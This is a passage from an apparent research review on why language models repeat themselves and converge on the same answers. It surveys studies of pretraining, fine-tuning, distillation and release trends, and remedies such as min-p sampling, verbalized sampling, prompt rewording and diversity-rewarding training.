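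SFT left the 68% figure for Olmo 3.1 32B unchanged, but it raised the popular answer's share of the candidates' total probability from 0.44 to 0.58. The models with the same favourite in the opening example change in the same way, because their ranking of answers stays the same while the top answer takes a larger share of the probability.

The models also agree on second choices. When they were asked for an inventor, 95% of the answers other than Edison were Tesla, and when they were asked for a condiment, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard. Chance seems unlikely to produce this if each model had arrived at its own ranking.

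In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) asked two families of models, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, for random digits, dice rolls and the like, and started each reply with one of 100 phrases. The numbers the base models produced most often depended heavily on the opening phrase. After supervised fine-tuning, the phrase hardly mattered, and the answers closely followed one of the distributions the base model had already produced.

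The researchers then searched the base model of one family for a distribution that resembled the other family's answers after SFT, and found a good match. They infer that such "seed" distributions come from the task and the data rather than from one model. The inference is shaky because the search selects the best fit from 100 candidates, so some resemblance is almost guaranteed. Also, the Allen Institute for AI post-trained both families, so their fine-tuning data may be similar.

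### How much shared text explains

Parikh found that the frequency of words on the web doesn't explain why base models share favourite answers. The models' favourite was a more common word than all their other answers in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up 4 of 828 answers to the request for a vegetable. If models drew answers in proportion to word frequency, the favourite would make up 12% of answers on average, but its actual share was 63%.

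Word frequency is a crude measure, though, because a model learns how often people write "oak" as an example of a tree, which may have little to do with how often they write it overall. In a preliminary analysis, Fortier and colleagues report that frequency in a pretraining corpus does not by itself predict the favourite metaphors, but they did not study the corpora in detail.

Another approach is to train several models on the same text and see how alike they become. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares training runs that differ only in their random seed, using models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. It measures the KL divergence between the runs' next-token predictions.

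The runs first grew more alike, while they were learning overall word frequencies, and then moved apart sharply as they began to use context. Larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The runs agreed well on function words such as "the" and "of", and much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended further apart than untrained models, which agree only because they give every token nearly the same probability.

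Training on identical text does not guarantee that models will agree on nouns such as "river" and "oak", the kind of word that matters here. But the divergence compares whole distributions, and two models can differ on hundreds of improbable words while giving the same word the highest probability. Agreement also improved with model size, and the largest of these models is tiny by current standards.

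Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, used somewhat larger base models and a different measure, the accuracy of a classifier trained to identify which model wrote a text. The last column of the table rescales this accuracy so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Base models compared | Accuracy | Guessing | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public families with different training data | 85.0% | 16.7% | 0.82 |
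| Three sizes trained on the same data | 55.6% | 33.3% | 0.33 |
| Three seeds, same size and same data | 46.1% | 33.3% | 0.19 |

A classifier compares distributions, so two models won't look alike to it just because each repeats itself. Models that shared their training data were much harder to tell apart than the public families, which suggests that data is a major source of likeness. However, the public families also differed in architecture and training settings. Some of the features that distinguished them were traces of how their developers had cleaned the web pages, such as strings of X's in place of email addresses, and these have little to do with favourite answers.

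Both experiments used identical text. Companies' corpora overlap only partly, and neither experiment tested how agreement changes with the amount of overlap.

### What fine-tuning can add

Fortier and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning creates favourite comparisons or brings out existing ones. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 950 general instructions plus 30 metaphors that taught it the format "[topic] is a [comparison]". None of the 30 concerned the five test topics or used the comparisons the researchers expected. The fine-tuned model still had clear favourites for four topics: a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt and a map for language. Its answers for hope were more mixed. On average across the five topics, the most common comparison made up 39% of 100 answers.

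The researchers then added a single metaphor about each test topic to the training data and fine-tuned again from the start.

- When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite, that comparison rose to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic.
- When it used the sixth most common comparison, that comparison reached only 1% to 12%.
- When it used an implausible food comparison, such as time as a sandwich, the model never reproduced it.

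A further test, on the topic of time alone, repeated the same example. One copy was enough to strengthen a plausible comparison, but an implausible one needed five to seven copies to take hold. This suggests that fine-tuning installs a plausible answer far more easily than an implausible one. The paper's summary goes too far in saying that fine-tuning can reveal and amplify convergence but not introduce it, since seven copies did introduce a new favourite.

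It is unclear how this carries over to commercial training. Training made 14 passes over the data, so the model was exposed to a single copy 14 times and to five copies 70 times. A dataset with millions of examples could easily contain many copies of one conventional answer, but they would be mixed with far more material. The study fine-tuned only one base model and covered one kind of task and five topics. It also injected isolated examples, so it did not test the effect of a general change in the data.

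These injection tests concern the favourites of a single model, but they are relevant to convergence across models. If two developers' base models already share a favourite, the fine-tuned models would end up with it too, even if the developers used quite different data. Where base models disagree, as they did about time, similar fine-tuning data could lead them to the same favourite, but the study did not fine-tune a second base model to test this.

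Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. They scored all the models on 32 cognitive biases rather than on favourite answers. One such bias is a tendency to be swayed by an irrelevant number in the question.

The models' bias scores grouped more by base model than by fine-tuning data. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for tighter, better-separated groups, was 0.104 for grouping by base model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. Even 0.104 is low, so the groups overlap a good deal. OLMo and T5 have very different architectures, so the grouping by base model can't be attributed to the pretraining text alone. The same pattern appeared in Llama 2 and Mistral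 models that other people had fine-tuned.

Training after the base can still change which answers a model gives most often. Parikh compared DeepSeek v3-0324 with the later v3.2, which continued training from the same base with a new reinforcement learning recipe. Their most frequent answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. Some differences are probably noise, because v3.2's answers varied widely and Parikh had only eight answers per model in each category. At a requested temperature of 0, v3.2 moved much closer to the usual answers.

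### Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 have different base models, and both have public versions after each stage of post-training. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu and colleagues compared answers from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 to 263 open-ended prompts at each stage. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Shared wording and matches between individual sentences also increased. There is no comparable figure for the base models, which needed worked examples in the prompt to produce answers.

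The drop at DPO is not strong evidence that preference optimization draws models together, because the distance between two models' answers also falls when each model becomes more repetitive. Fortier and colleagues measured repetition in nearly the same models on similar prompts. Between SFT and DPO, the average distance between two answers from the same model fell from 0.210 to 0.178 for Olmo 3 and from 0.294 to 0.198 for Tulu 3. The average drop was about a quarter, compared with about a third for the distance between the models.

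The two studies used different embedding models, so we can't subtract one set of distances from the other. Still, the two drops were similar in size, which suggests that much of the apparent convergence at DPO came from each model narrowing its own output around answers that were already close to the other's. Measuring both kinds of distance with the same embeddings and prompts, then subtracting the within-model distances from the between-model distance, would show whether this is right.

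Parikh tracked the same families on one-word answers. The table gives the share of each version's answers that matched the most common answer in his panel of 105 models.

| Model | Base | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

Here SFT accounts for most of the movement toward the usual answers, and DPO moved Tulu 3 slightly away from them. Part of the jump at SFT occurred because the model learned to answer the question, whereas base models often continue the text in some other way. The contrast with the embedding distances may also be due to the task. Preference optimization could make longer answers more alike in tone, structure and supporting detail, which one-word answers lack, without changing which tree a model names.

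Qiu and colleagues found that some habits of presentation diverged. Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 differed increasingly in whether they used headers and whether they opened or closed with stock phrases, although their use of lists became more similar. A model can thus develop a fixed layout of its own while the ideas in its answers become more like another model's.

The Allen Institute for AI built both training lines, which limits what we can infer about rival companies from the comparison. If the two lines share instructions or preference pairs, the falling distance may come from that overlap. If they don't, the fall would be more surprising and would suggest that the cause lies in the base models or in a bias common to different preference datasets, such as raters' liking for familiar text, discussed in the previous section.

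### Training on other models' answers

Developers often fine-tune a model on answers that another model wrote, a practice called distillation. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) tested its effect with a classifier that predicts which of two models wrote an answer. Fine-tuning the Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B base models on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues cut the classifier's accuracy from 96.5% to 59.8%, where random guessing would give 50%.

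In a second test, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. The classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, because each had picked up patterns in the answers it was trained on.

A classifier can succeed by finding a single consistent difference, such as a favourite opening word, so an accuracy of 98.9% doesn't mean that the two copies produced different ideas. An accuracy near 50% is more informative, because it means that a strong classifier found few consistent differences of any kind.

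But the ChatGPT experiment doesn't separate the effect of distillation from the effect of sharing training data. Both models trained on the same dialogues, and two models trained on the same human-written answers might have become just as hard to distinguish. Comparing the ChatGPT dialogues with an equally large and equally uniform human dataset would show whether it matters that the data came from a teacher model.

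The result also seems to conflict with that of Itzhak and colleagues, whose models still showed the influence of their base model after fine-tuning on shared data. But the two studies measured different things. Fine-tuning may largely determine how a model writes and have less effect on how it weighs options in a decision. Favourite answers could be a matter of either writing or decision-making.

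Outside controlled experiments, the evidence is circumstantial. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) found that a small classifier could not distinguish DeepSeek-V3's answers from GPT-4o's (its error rate was 48.7%), though it separated other pairs of models fairly well. A much stronger classifier was still wrong 30% of the time. Direct distillation could explain the similarity, but so could similar instruction data or ChatGPT answers that had spread across the web before DeepSeek collected its pretraining text.

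*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for Grok. A classifier that had never seen Grok's answers had to sort them among five other models, and it assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. The classifier had no "none of these" option, so the figure shows that ChatGPT was the closest of the five but not how close it was.

The word "serendipity" illustrates how a favourite might spread between models. The models in Parikh's panel chose it 46% of the time when asked to "pick a word". The Olmo 3.1 32B base model never produced it in 199 usable answers, but after SFT it was the top answer, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. Some of these examples are synthetic records of an assistant using software tools, in which a random-word tool returns "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word.

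The word that one language model gives most often could have entered the dataset this way and passed to the next model. Parikh did not remove those examples and retrain, so the evidence is only correlational. Later training reduced the word's share of Olmo's answers to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning, so Olmo ended up further from the other models on this prompt than it had been after SFT.

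### Correct and conventional answers

Models may also agree because they have all learned something true about the world or about people. When a question has a right answer, accurate models will agree on it, so only their shared errors need another explanation. On open-ended requests, models can agree because they have learned the conventional answer. If most people think of an oak when they hear "tree", any competent model will learn that convention and answer "oak".

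Parikh compared his panel's answers with published records of the first example people gave when they listed members of a category. These people were mostly American undergraduates around 2004. In 18 of 20 shared categories, the models' answers were more concentrated than people's. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers and 31% of people's. To allow for repetition within each model, Parikh also gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data.

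| | Models, one vote each | People |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top answer | 75% | 34% |
| Effective number of answers | 2.2 | 8.9 |

Convention does not fully explain why models agree. Sharpening could turn a top answer with a 34% share among people into a nearly unanimous one, but models and people would then have the same top answer, and they did in only 5 of the 14 categories. Although 92% of the models' votes went to answers that some people gave, the models often agreed on one that was not the most common among these people. For example, 14% of people named "orange" as their first fruit, but it accounted for only 3 of the models' 828 answers.

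A different group of people might match the models better. The students were young, lived in one country and answered two decades ago. When asked for a country, 66% of them named the United States, a result there is no reason to expect from a model. Written text might also have its own conventions. People writing a worked example or a children's book may choose "apple" as the fruit more often than people naming the first fruit that comes to mind.

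Written reasoning appears to push models towards the conventional answer too. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with their default reasoning settings. On average, answers given with reasoning were about one and a half times as common among the other models as answers given without it. A model asked to name a tree, for example, may consider several and settle on the most obvious one. If so, some of the agreement arises while models are answering, and separately trained models could agree without sharing any unusual data.

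### Causes that remain entangled

None of these studies has isolated how much each source contributes to the agreement between finished models. The experiments with identical pretraining text used only base models and did not measure favourite answers. The injection experiments fine-tuned a single base model. The distillation experiments changed the teacher and the dataset together. None of the studies swapped preference data between models while holding everything else fixed.

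To separate the sources, researchers would need to apply a crossed design like that of Itzhak and colleagues to favourite answers. They would fine-tune several base models separately on answers written by people and on answers written by one model, then train each resulting model separately on two sets of preferences. To test the effect of pretraining text, they would also have to train base models from scratch on corpora with different amounts of overlap. At every stage, they would need enough samples from each model to tell a new shared favourite from an old one that had merely become more probable.

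## Whether the two failures rise and fall together

Repetition is easier to measure than convergence because it requires answers from only one model. But comparisons across releases, languages and topics suggest that the two don't always rise and fall together, so measuring repetition isn't enough to track convergence. Models have become more repetitive on most measures since 2024, but whether they have also become more similar to one another depends on the measure.

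Raw figures overstate the link between the two failures, because the distance between two models' answers also falls when each model becomes more repetitive (see the section on splitting variety).

### Five model families from 2024 to 2026

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu and colleagues compared fifteen open models, one release per year from each of the Gemma, Qwen, OLMo, GLM and Granite families. They collected at least 30 usable answers from each model to each of 279 prompts and calculated distances on 25 metrics. Between 2024 and 2026, distance within models changed significantly on 22 metrics and fell on 17 of them. Distance between models changed significantly on 21 metrics and rose on 14 of them.

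On some metrics, the distance between models and the distance within them moved in opposite directions. The table gives two examples. The gap is the first distance minus the second. For metrics like these, which compare one number per answer, the gap is 0 only if all the models have the same distribution.

| Metric | Year | Within models | Between models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How common the words are | 2024 | 0.097 | 0.138 | 0.041 |
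| | 2026 | 0.080 | 0.183 | 0.103 |
| Function words per 100 words | 2024 | 2.942 | 3.991 | 1.049 |
| | 2026 | 2.452 | 5.178 | 2.726 |

Both gaps grew to about two and a half times their original size. Each model's vocabulary became more consistent, and the models' vocabularies became less alike.

Metrics of content and layout give a more mixed picture.

| Metric | Change in distance between models |
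|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10.0% |
| Sentence-level matching | +9.6% |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | +1.2% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Length of answer | +31.5% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Stock opening phrase | +85.1% |
| Stock closing phrase | +169.0% |

The rise in 14 of 21 metrics is weak evidence that models are generally becoming more different from one another. If each metric were an independent coin toss, at least 14 of 21 would rise about 9% of the time, whereas at least 17 of 22 would fall less than 1% of the time. The trend towards repetition within models is therefore much clearer than the trend towards differences between them. However, the metrics are not fully independent, since two concern lists and two concern emphasis such as bold type.

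The largest increases could come from very few models. If none of the five models ended with an offer of further help and one then began to do so every time, four of the ten pairs of models would differ, and the distance would rise from 0 to 0.4. Qiu and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling prompts, so the intervals show that a change would probably hold for other prompts, but not for other models. The models also differ in size and architecture from year to year.

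*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) reports that newer instruction-tuned models write news text with less varied grammar and vocabulary than an earlier generation did, while human news text stayed stable. Each model's grammar could become less varied even as the models came to differ more from one another.

### Three years of creative tasks

In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about convergence. They tested 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered 100 open-ended requests from Jiang and colleagues' Infinity-Chat collection and listed unusual uses for ten everyday objects. They grouped the models by release date into nine consecutive periods and measured the embedding distance between models from different providers within each period.

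The distance fell on both tasks. For unusual uses, it dropped from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. For the open-ended requests, it dropped only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly from 2025 onwards. To check that the trend did not depend on companies with many models, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, randomly choosing one model per company in each period, and the distance fell in every run.

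That check varies the models but keeps the same prompts, and ten objects are a small sample of creative tasks. The earliest periods also have the most influence on the fitted trend, even though they contain few models.

A more serious limitation is that each model answered each prompt only once, so the study can't distinguish convergence from collapse. If each model's own lists of uses had become more alike by about 0.1, the distance between models would have fallen by the same amount without any model moving towards another.

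### Why the two studies disagree

Most of the disagreement comes from the metric. Both teams took prompts from Infinity-Chat and found that the embedding distance between models fell, by 10% in the five open families and by about 5% in the larger panel. The opposite trend appears only when Qiu and colleagues compare individual sentences, wording or style, none of which Patel and colleagues measured.

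The task affects the size of the decline more than its direction. With the same models and embeddings, the distance fell by more than 20% for unusual uses and about 5% for ordinary requests.

The choice of models is harder to rule out. The five families are fairly small open models, while the larger panel includes many commercial ones. The two panels' results agree on embedding distance, so the choice of models probably isn't the main cause. But sentence-level distance could have fallen among the commercial models even as it rose among the open ones. Applying sentence-level matching to the larger panel's answers would settle this.

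Even the decline that both studies found may come from repetition within each model. For the 18 models that Qiu and colleagues studied, a 10% decline ending at the current average of 0.176 would be a drop of about 0.02. A fall in distance within models from about 0.12 to the current 0.10 would be enough to produce all of that drop.

The sentence-level result also has a weakness, because some of the 9.6% rise may reflect how much models write rather than what they write about. A long answer contains sentences with no counterpart in a short one, and differences in length between models grew by nearly a third. The human ratings described in the section on metrics don't clearly favour either measure, so they don't show which trend is correct.

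### One-word answers across releases

One-word answers avoid both problems because a researcher can count exact matches. Parikh scores each model, in bits, by how rare its answers are among those of the other models. Each additional bit means the answers are half as common, so a low score means the model gives conventional answers.

Across 58 models from six major developers, later releases tended to give more conventional answers (a rank correlation of −0.27). But this comparison mixes small models with flagships. When Parikh compared models only within each group, the correlation shrank to −0.12, too weak to distinguish from zero.

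The developers' models also show no single trend towards convergence. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time. Claude models did too at first, falling from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, the lowest score in the panel. Some later Claude releases moved away from the usual answers, including Fable 5 at 1.76 bits and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98, while others, such as Opus 5.5 at 1.35, stayed fairly close to them.

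In the same data, repetitive models are usually also conventional ones. The number of distinct answers a model gives correlates with the rarity of its answers at 0.85. Part of that correlation is automatic, because a model that varies its answers will give rare ones more often. When Parikh scored only each model's most frequent answer to each prompt, the correlation fell to 0.66.

Even 0.66 may be too high, because with eight answers per prompt, chance partly determines which answer a highly variable model gives most often. WizardLM-2, for example, scored 3.04 bits on all its answers and 1.95 on its most frequent ones, but only 0.94 at temperature 0.

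A correlation of 0.66 also leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Claude Fable 5 is highly repetitive, yet its most frequent answers scored 1.81 bits, compared with 1.08 for Claude Sonnet 5. Fable 5 is therefore less conventional than one would expect from its repetitiveness alone.

Both measures moved together between the two DeepSeek releases from the previous section, mostly because wider sampling automatically produces rarer answers. DeepSeek v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of 96 categories, while the later v3.2 did so in only 7. The rarity of the answers rose from 1.61 bits in v3-0324 to 3.23 in v3.2, so v3.2 seemed both less repetitive and much less conventional. At temperature 0, however, the difference in rarity shrank from 1.62 bits to 0.55. About two-thirds of the apparent move away from other models therefore came from wider sampling.

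### The exception of Basque

In 12 of the 13 languages that Davey and colleagues studied, answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people, but in Basque they were less alike. Two answers from the same model were still more similar in Basque than two people's answers, by 0.076 on average. That was the smallest such difference in any of the languages; in Russian it was 0.270. Under a second embedding model, the Basque difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

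Basque thus looks like a case of collapse without convergence, but some of the differences between models probably come from errors, since the smallest Gemma models produced incoherent text in Basque. Davey and colleagues also compared different models in only one embedding space. Comparing only models that write Basque well would show whether they differ more in that language.

### Twelve metaphor topics

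Comparing topics is another test, because the same models can be repetitive on one topic and varied on another. Schaeffer and colleagues used Rao's quadratic entropy to measure the variety of 15 models' metaphors on twelve topics, both within models and pooled across them. Subtracting the within-model value from the pooled value gives the between-model part, which for time is $0.301-0.144=0.157$. The table shows three of the topics.

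| Topic | Within models | Pooled | Between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.144 | 0.301 | 0.157 |
| Travel | 0.224 | 0.351 | 0.127 |
| Food | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.177 |

Of the twelve topics, time has the least variety within models but the fourth-largest difference between them. Travel is nearly the reverse, with the fourth-highest variety within models and the smallest difference between them (tied with the Internet). Food is high on both measures. Part of the figure for time probably reflects the lists of metaphors that some models gave.

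Across the twelve topics, the correlation between the within-model and between-model parts of pooled variety is only 0.23. The rankings by within-model and pooled variety are almost the same, with a correlation of 0.92, but they are bound to be similar because pooled variety includes the within-model part. The high correlation therefore doesn't show that one measurement could replace the other.

This low figure depends partly on the method, because Rao's between-model part shrinks when each model's answers vary widely. Dividing that part by 1 minus the within-model variety roughly corrects for this. The corrected values average 0.187 across the topics, close to the 0.184 that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained by rescaling every centre to length 1. With this correction, time scores 0.18, travel 0.16 and food 0.24, and the correlation with within-model variety rises to 0.52.

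With only twelve topics, a rank correlation must reach about 0.59 before chance is an unlikely explanation. The data are therefore compatible both with no relation between the two failures and with a fairly strong one.

The topics also rank differently when variety is measured by labels for the main idea of each metaphor. Hope is less varied than travel by pooled embedding variety but more varied by the labels, since its most common idea accounts for 24% of answers, compared with 42% for travel. The labels cover only six or seven answers per model on each topic, too few to reliably separate the variety of ideas within models from the variety between them.

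Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five new wordings of the prompts, all of which increased average variety within models. Four of the five reduced the differences between models by 3% to 12% on the measure with rescaled centres. But all five increased those differences when measured by effective rank, which does not depend on how far apart the centres are.

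## Remedies that widen a single model

Users can try to get more varied answers by changing a sampling setting or rewording a prompt, both of which cost almost nothing. Developers can also retrain a model, which costs much more. Nearly all tests of these remedies compare a model's answers only with other answers from the same model, so they show whether a remedy reduces within-model collapse but rarely whether it changes how much answers differ between models.

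### Temperature and min-p

Raising the temperature increases variety but lowers quality. Springer and colleagues sampled stories at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.1 from models trained with ordinary SFT. Judged quality fell as the temperature rose, and beyond a certain point variety stopped increasing. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues also found that answers stayed similar at high temperatures. They attribute part of the problem to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply.

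Sampling from a model's unaltered probabilities doesn't recover all the variety of its training text. Wu and Farnia compared short continuations using an effective number closely related to the Vendi Score. For the base model OLMo, it was 339 for the training text, 297 with unaltered probabilities, 287 with top-p, and 219 when the software always chose the most likely token. They propose generating several continuations for each prompt and giving more weight to the underrepresented ones. This needs no retraining, but it multiplies the computation for each answer and can only promote text that the model has already produced.

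Min-p sampling is meant to make high temperatures usable. At each step, it discards every token whose probability is below a fixed fraction of the top token's. With a fraction of 0.1, a token needs a probability of at least 0.09 if the top token has 0.9, but only 0.01 if the top token has 0.1. More tokens therefore survive when the probability is spread across many of them than when it is concentrated on a few. At any temperature, discarding unlikely tokens can only narrow the choice at that step, so min-p adds variety only if it lets people raise the temperature without getting nonsense.

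The order in which the software applies min-p and temperature matters. Suppose "river" has a probability of 0.95 and "thief" 0.05. If the software applies min-p first, it removes "thief" for falling below the cutoff of 0.095, and no temperature can restore it. If the software first applies a temperature of 2, "thief" rises to 0.19, which is above the cutoff.

Jiang and colleagues tested min-p with a fraction of 0.1 and a temperature of 2. Similarity was above 0.7 for 81% of response pairs and above 0.8 for 61.2%, the figures that the section on open-ended prompts compared with pairs of different ideas. With ordinary sampling, average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of the combinations of model and prompt. They say that both tests used the same setup, so the 61.2% may also be a share of those combinations rather than of pairs. If so, min-p reduced repetition noticeably, though the higher temperature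 could explain the drop. The earlier comparison with pairs of different ideas would also be less exact. Their figures for similarity between models all come from ordinary sampling.

### The dispute over min-p

The paper that introduced min-p, by Minh Nhat Nguyen and colleagues, was among the highest-scoring submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It reported that people rated min-p's output above top-p's for both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the ratings in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disagreed. Two of the three later worked on the re-examination of the Hivemind study.

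The raters had also scored plain temperature sampling, but Nguyen and colleagues left those scores, a third of the total, out of their original report. Schaeffer and colleagues ran twelve tests comparing min-p with both alternatives on quality and diversity at three temperatures. Five favoured min-p at the usual 5% level. After a correction for the number of tests, only one still did, and it measured quality, not diversity, at a temperature of 3.

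With 53 raters and a strict correction, the reanalysis could have missed a small gain in diversity. The strongest diversity result, comparing min-p with top-p at a temperature of 1, had a p-value of 0.006, just above the corrected threshold of 0.004. The ratings therefore don't demonstrate a benefit, but they also don't establish the critique's stronger claim that min-p does not improve diversity.

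Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study, in which the software applied temperature before min-p instead of after. Min-p led only in settings where it scored lower on quality and diversity than it did in other settings. Someone looking for the best text would have chosen one of those other settings, where min-p had no advantage. Since nobody has shown that min-p increases variety, its limited effect in the Hivemind study is weak evidence about whether other remedies would work.

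### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling, the prompting method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, replaces a request for one answer with a request for a set of answers and their probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The prompt asks for five responses, each with a numeric probability. It tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution, or from its tails, where each response has a probability below 0.10.
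2. The model writes five responses with a number beside each. These numbers are ordinary generated text, separate from the probabilities that the software uses to draw tokens.
3. The user picks one response or keeps them all. Anyone who needs more than five repeats the request, because quality drops when a single call asks for too many.

Zhang and colleagues reason that each kind of request has its own most typical reply. The most typical reply to "Tell me a joke about coffee" is one stock joke, but for a request for a distribution of jokes, it is a spread like the one in the pretraining text. They tested this by asking for US states. Direct requests kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas. When asked for a distribution instead, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote probabilities that, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in a public pretraining corpus (KL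 divergence of 0.12).

On poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of direct prompting. It raised human ratings by 25.7% and recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Larger models gained more than smaller ones, and the researchers found no loss of factual accuracy or safety. Lowering the probability limit in the prompt increased diversity further.

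Asking for probabilities may add less variety than asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for many answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. The table shows the percentage of possible answers the models covered when allowed to give up to 50.

| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list, asked for in the user's prompt | 88.6 | 89.8 |
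| List with probabilities, user's prompt | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| Plain list, asked for in the system prompt | 72.0 | 68.1 |
| List with probabilities, system prompt | 79.2 | 68.6 |

Moving the instruction to the system prompt, where Zhang and colleagues put it, reduced coverage by 11 to 22 points. Adding probabilities helped Llama and, in one position, hurt GPT-4o. Coverage doesn't measure how often each answer appears, so the comparison doesn't test whether verbalized sampling reproduces a realistic distribution. On creative writing, Zhang and colleagues found that their method did better than plain lists.

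Both kinds of list gain variety because the model conditions each answer on the earlier ones. Two people who each make one request could still receive nearly the same five jokes. Comparing answers across separate requests, as well as within each one, would show how much the method helps a large group of users.

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether verbalized sampling makes models more or less alike. Their explanation suggests that the method could make them more alike, since models pretrained on similar text would recover similar distributions.

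### Rewording the request

The 2026 re-examination of the Hivemind study did measure the effect on differences between models. Schaeffer and colleagues took the prompt "Write a metaphor about" followed by a topic, and tried five new phrasings chosen in advance:

- asking for a "creative" metaphor
- asking for an original, memorable one without clichés
- asking for inspiration from an unexpected domain
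- telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- telling it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else

Fifteen models answered each phrasing 50 times on each of twelve topics. The poet prompt had the largest overall effect.

| Measure | Original prompt | Poet prompt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank within models | 17.4 | 28.9 | +66% |
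| Effective rank between models | 6.47 | 8.14 | +26% |
| Effective rank of the pool | 43.7 | 120.2 | +175% |
| Rao's quadratic entropy of the pool | 0.341 | 0.443 | +30% |

Rao's measure showed no such gain between models (see the previous section). With centres rescaled to length 1, the poet prompt reduced the differences between models on 11 of the 12 topics. Some of the rise in effective rank may be noise, because a model's centre is estimated less precisely from 50 varied answers than from 50 similar ones.

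Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that rewording moves the models towards being both varied and different from one another. The figures for Rao's measure suggest otherwise. If $w$ is the variety within models and $b$ is the difference between rescaled centres, the pooled variety is approximately

$$w + b\,(1-w).$$

For the original prompt, this gives $0.191+0.184\times0.809=0.340$, almost exactly the measured 0.341. For the poet prompt, the pooled variety is 0.443, and $b$ is between 3% and 12% below 0.184. Solving for $w$ gives 0.32 to 0.34, which leaves a between-model part of 0.11 to 0.12. The share of variety between models therefore fell from 44% to about a quarter. The pool was 1.8 times as varied as a typical model with the original prompt, but only about 1.3 to 1.4 times with the poet prompt. Rewording the prompt made asking the same model again much more useful and reduced the relative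 benefit of switching models.

More varied embeddings don't necessarily mean more ideas. Claude Fable 5 labelled the core idea of 100 answers for each topic under the original prompt, the poet prompt and the prompt to avoid what other models would write. The most common idea's share fell from 39% of answers to 18% and 20% under the two new prompts. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and this increase was not statistically significant.

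However, the count included an idea only if at least ten of the 100 answers expressed it. Forty answers with forty different ideas would all count as unclassifiable, and the unclassifiable share rose from 20% to about 40%. The test can show that the leading idea became less common, but it can't show whether the unclassifiable answers expressed many rare new ideas or were just hard to label.

Of the five prompts, the one telling models to avoid what other models would write raised pooled variety the least, by 10% on Rao's measure. If models share their second choices, as Parikh found for one-word answers, telling them all to avoid the most common answer may lead many of them to the same second choice. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether any of the new prompts made the metaphors better or worse.

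### Rewarding variety during training

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), or DivPO, changes how developers choose the pairs of answers for preference optimization. They sample several answers from the model and split them at a reward threshold. The preferred answer is the most unusual one above the threshold, and the rejected answer is the least unusual one below it. The training step is ordinary DPO.

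Suppose a model suggests eight café names and five score above the threshold: four puns on "bean" and "Saltmarsh". A standard method might prefer the highest-scoring pun, but DivPO would prefer "Saltmarsh" even if it scored slightly lower. Above the threshold, DivPO ignores the small differences in reward that a weak KL penalty can turn into enormous odds, as the section on training a single model showed.

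*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces mode-conditioned diversity alignment (MoDA), which uses reinforcement learning instead. The model answers each prompt six times, each time with a different instruction from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The roles have no descriptions, so any specialization has to emerge in training. A reward model scores the quality of each answer, and an answer can earn a diversity reward only if its score clears a threshold based on five answers from the original model. For an answer with embedding $e_i$, scaled to length 1, that reward is

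$$d_i=\min_{j\neq i}\frac{1-e_i\cdot e_j}{2},$$

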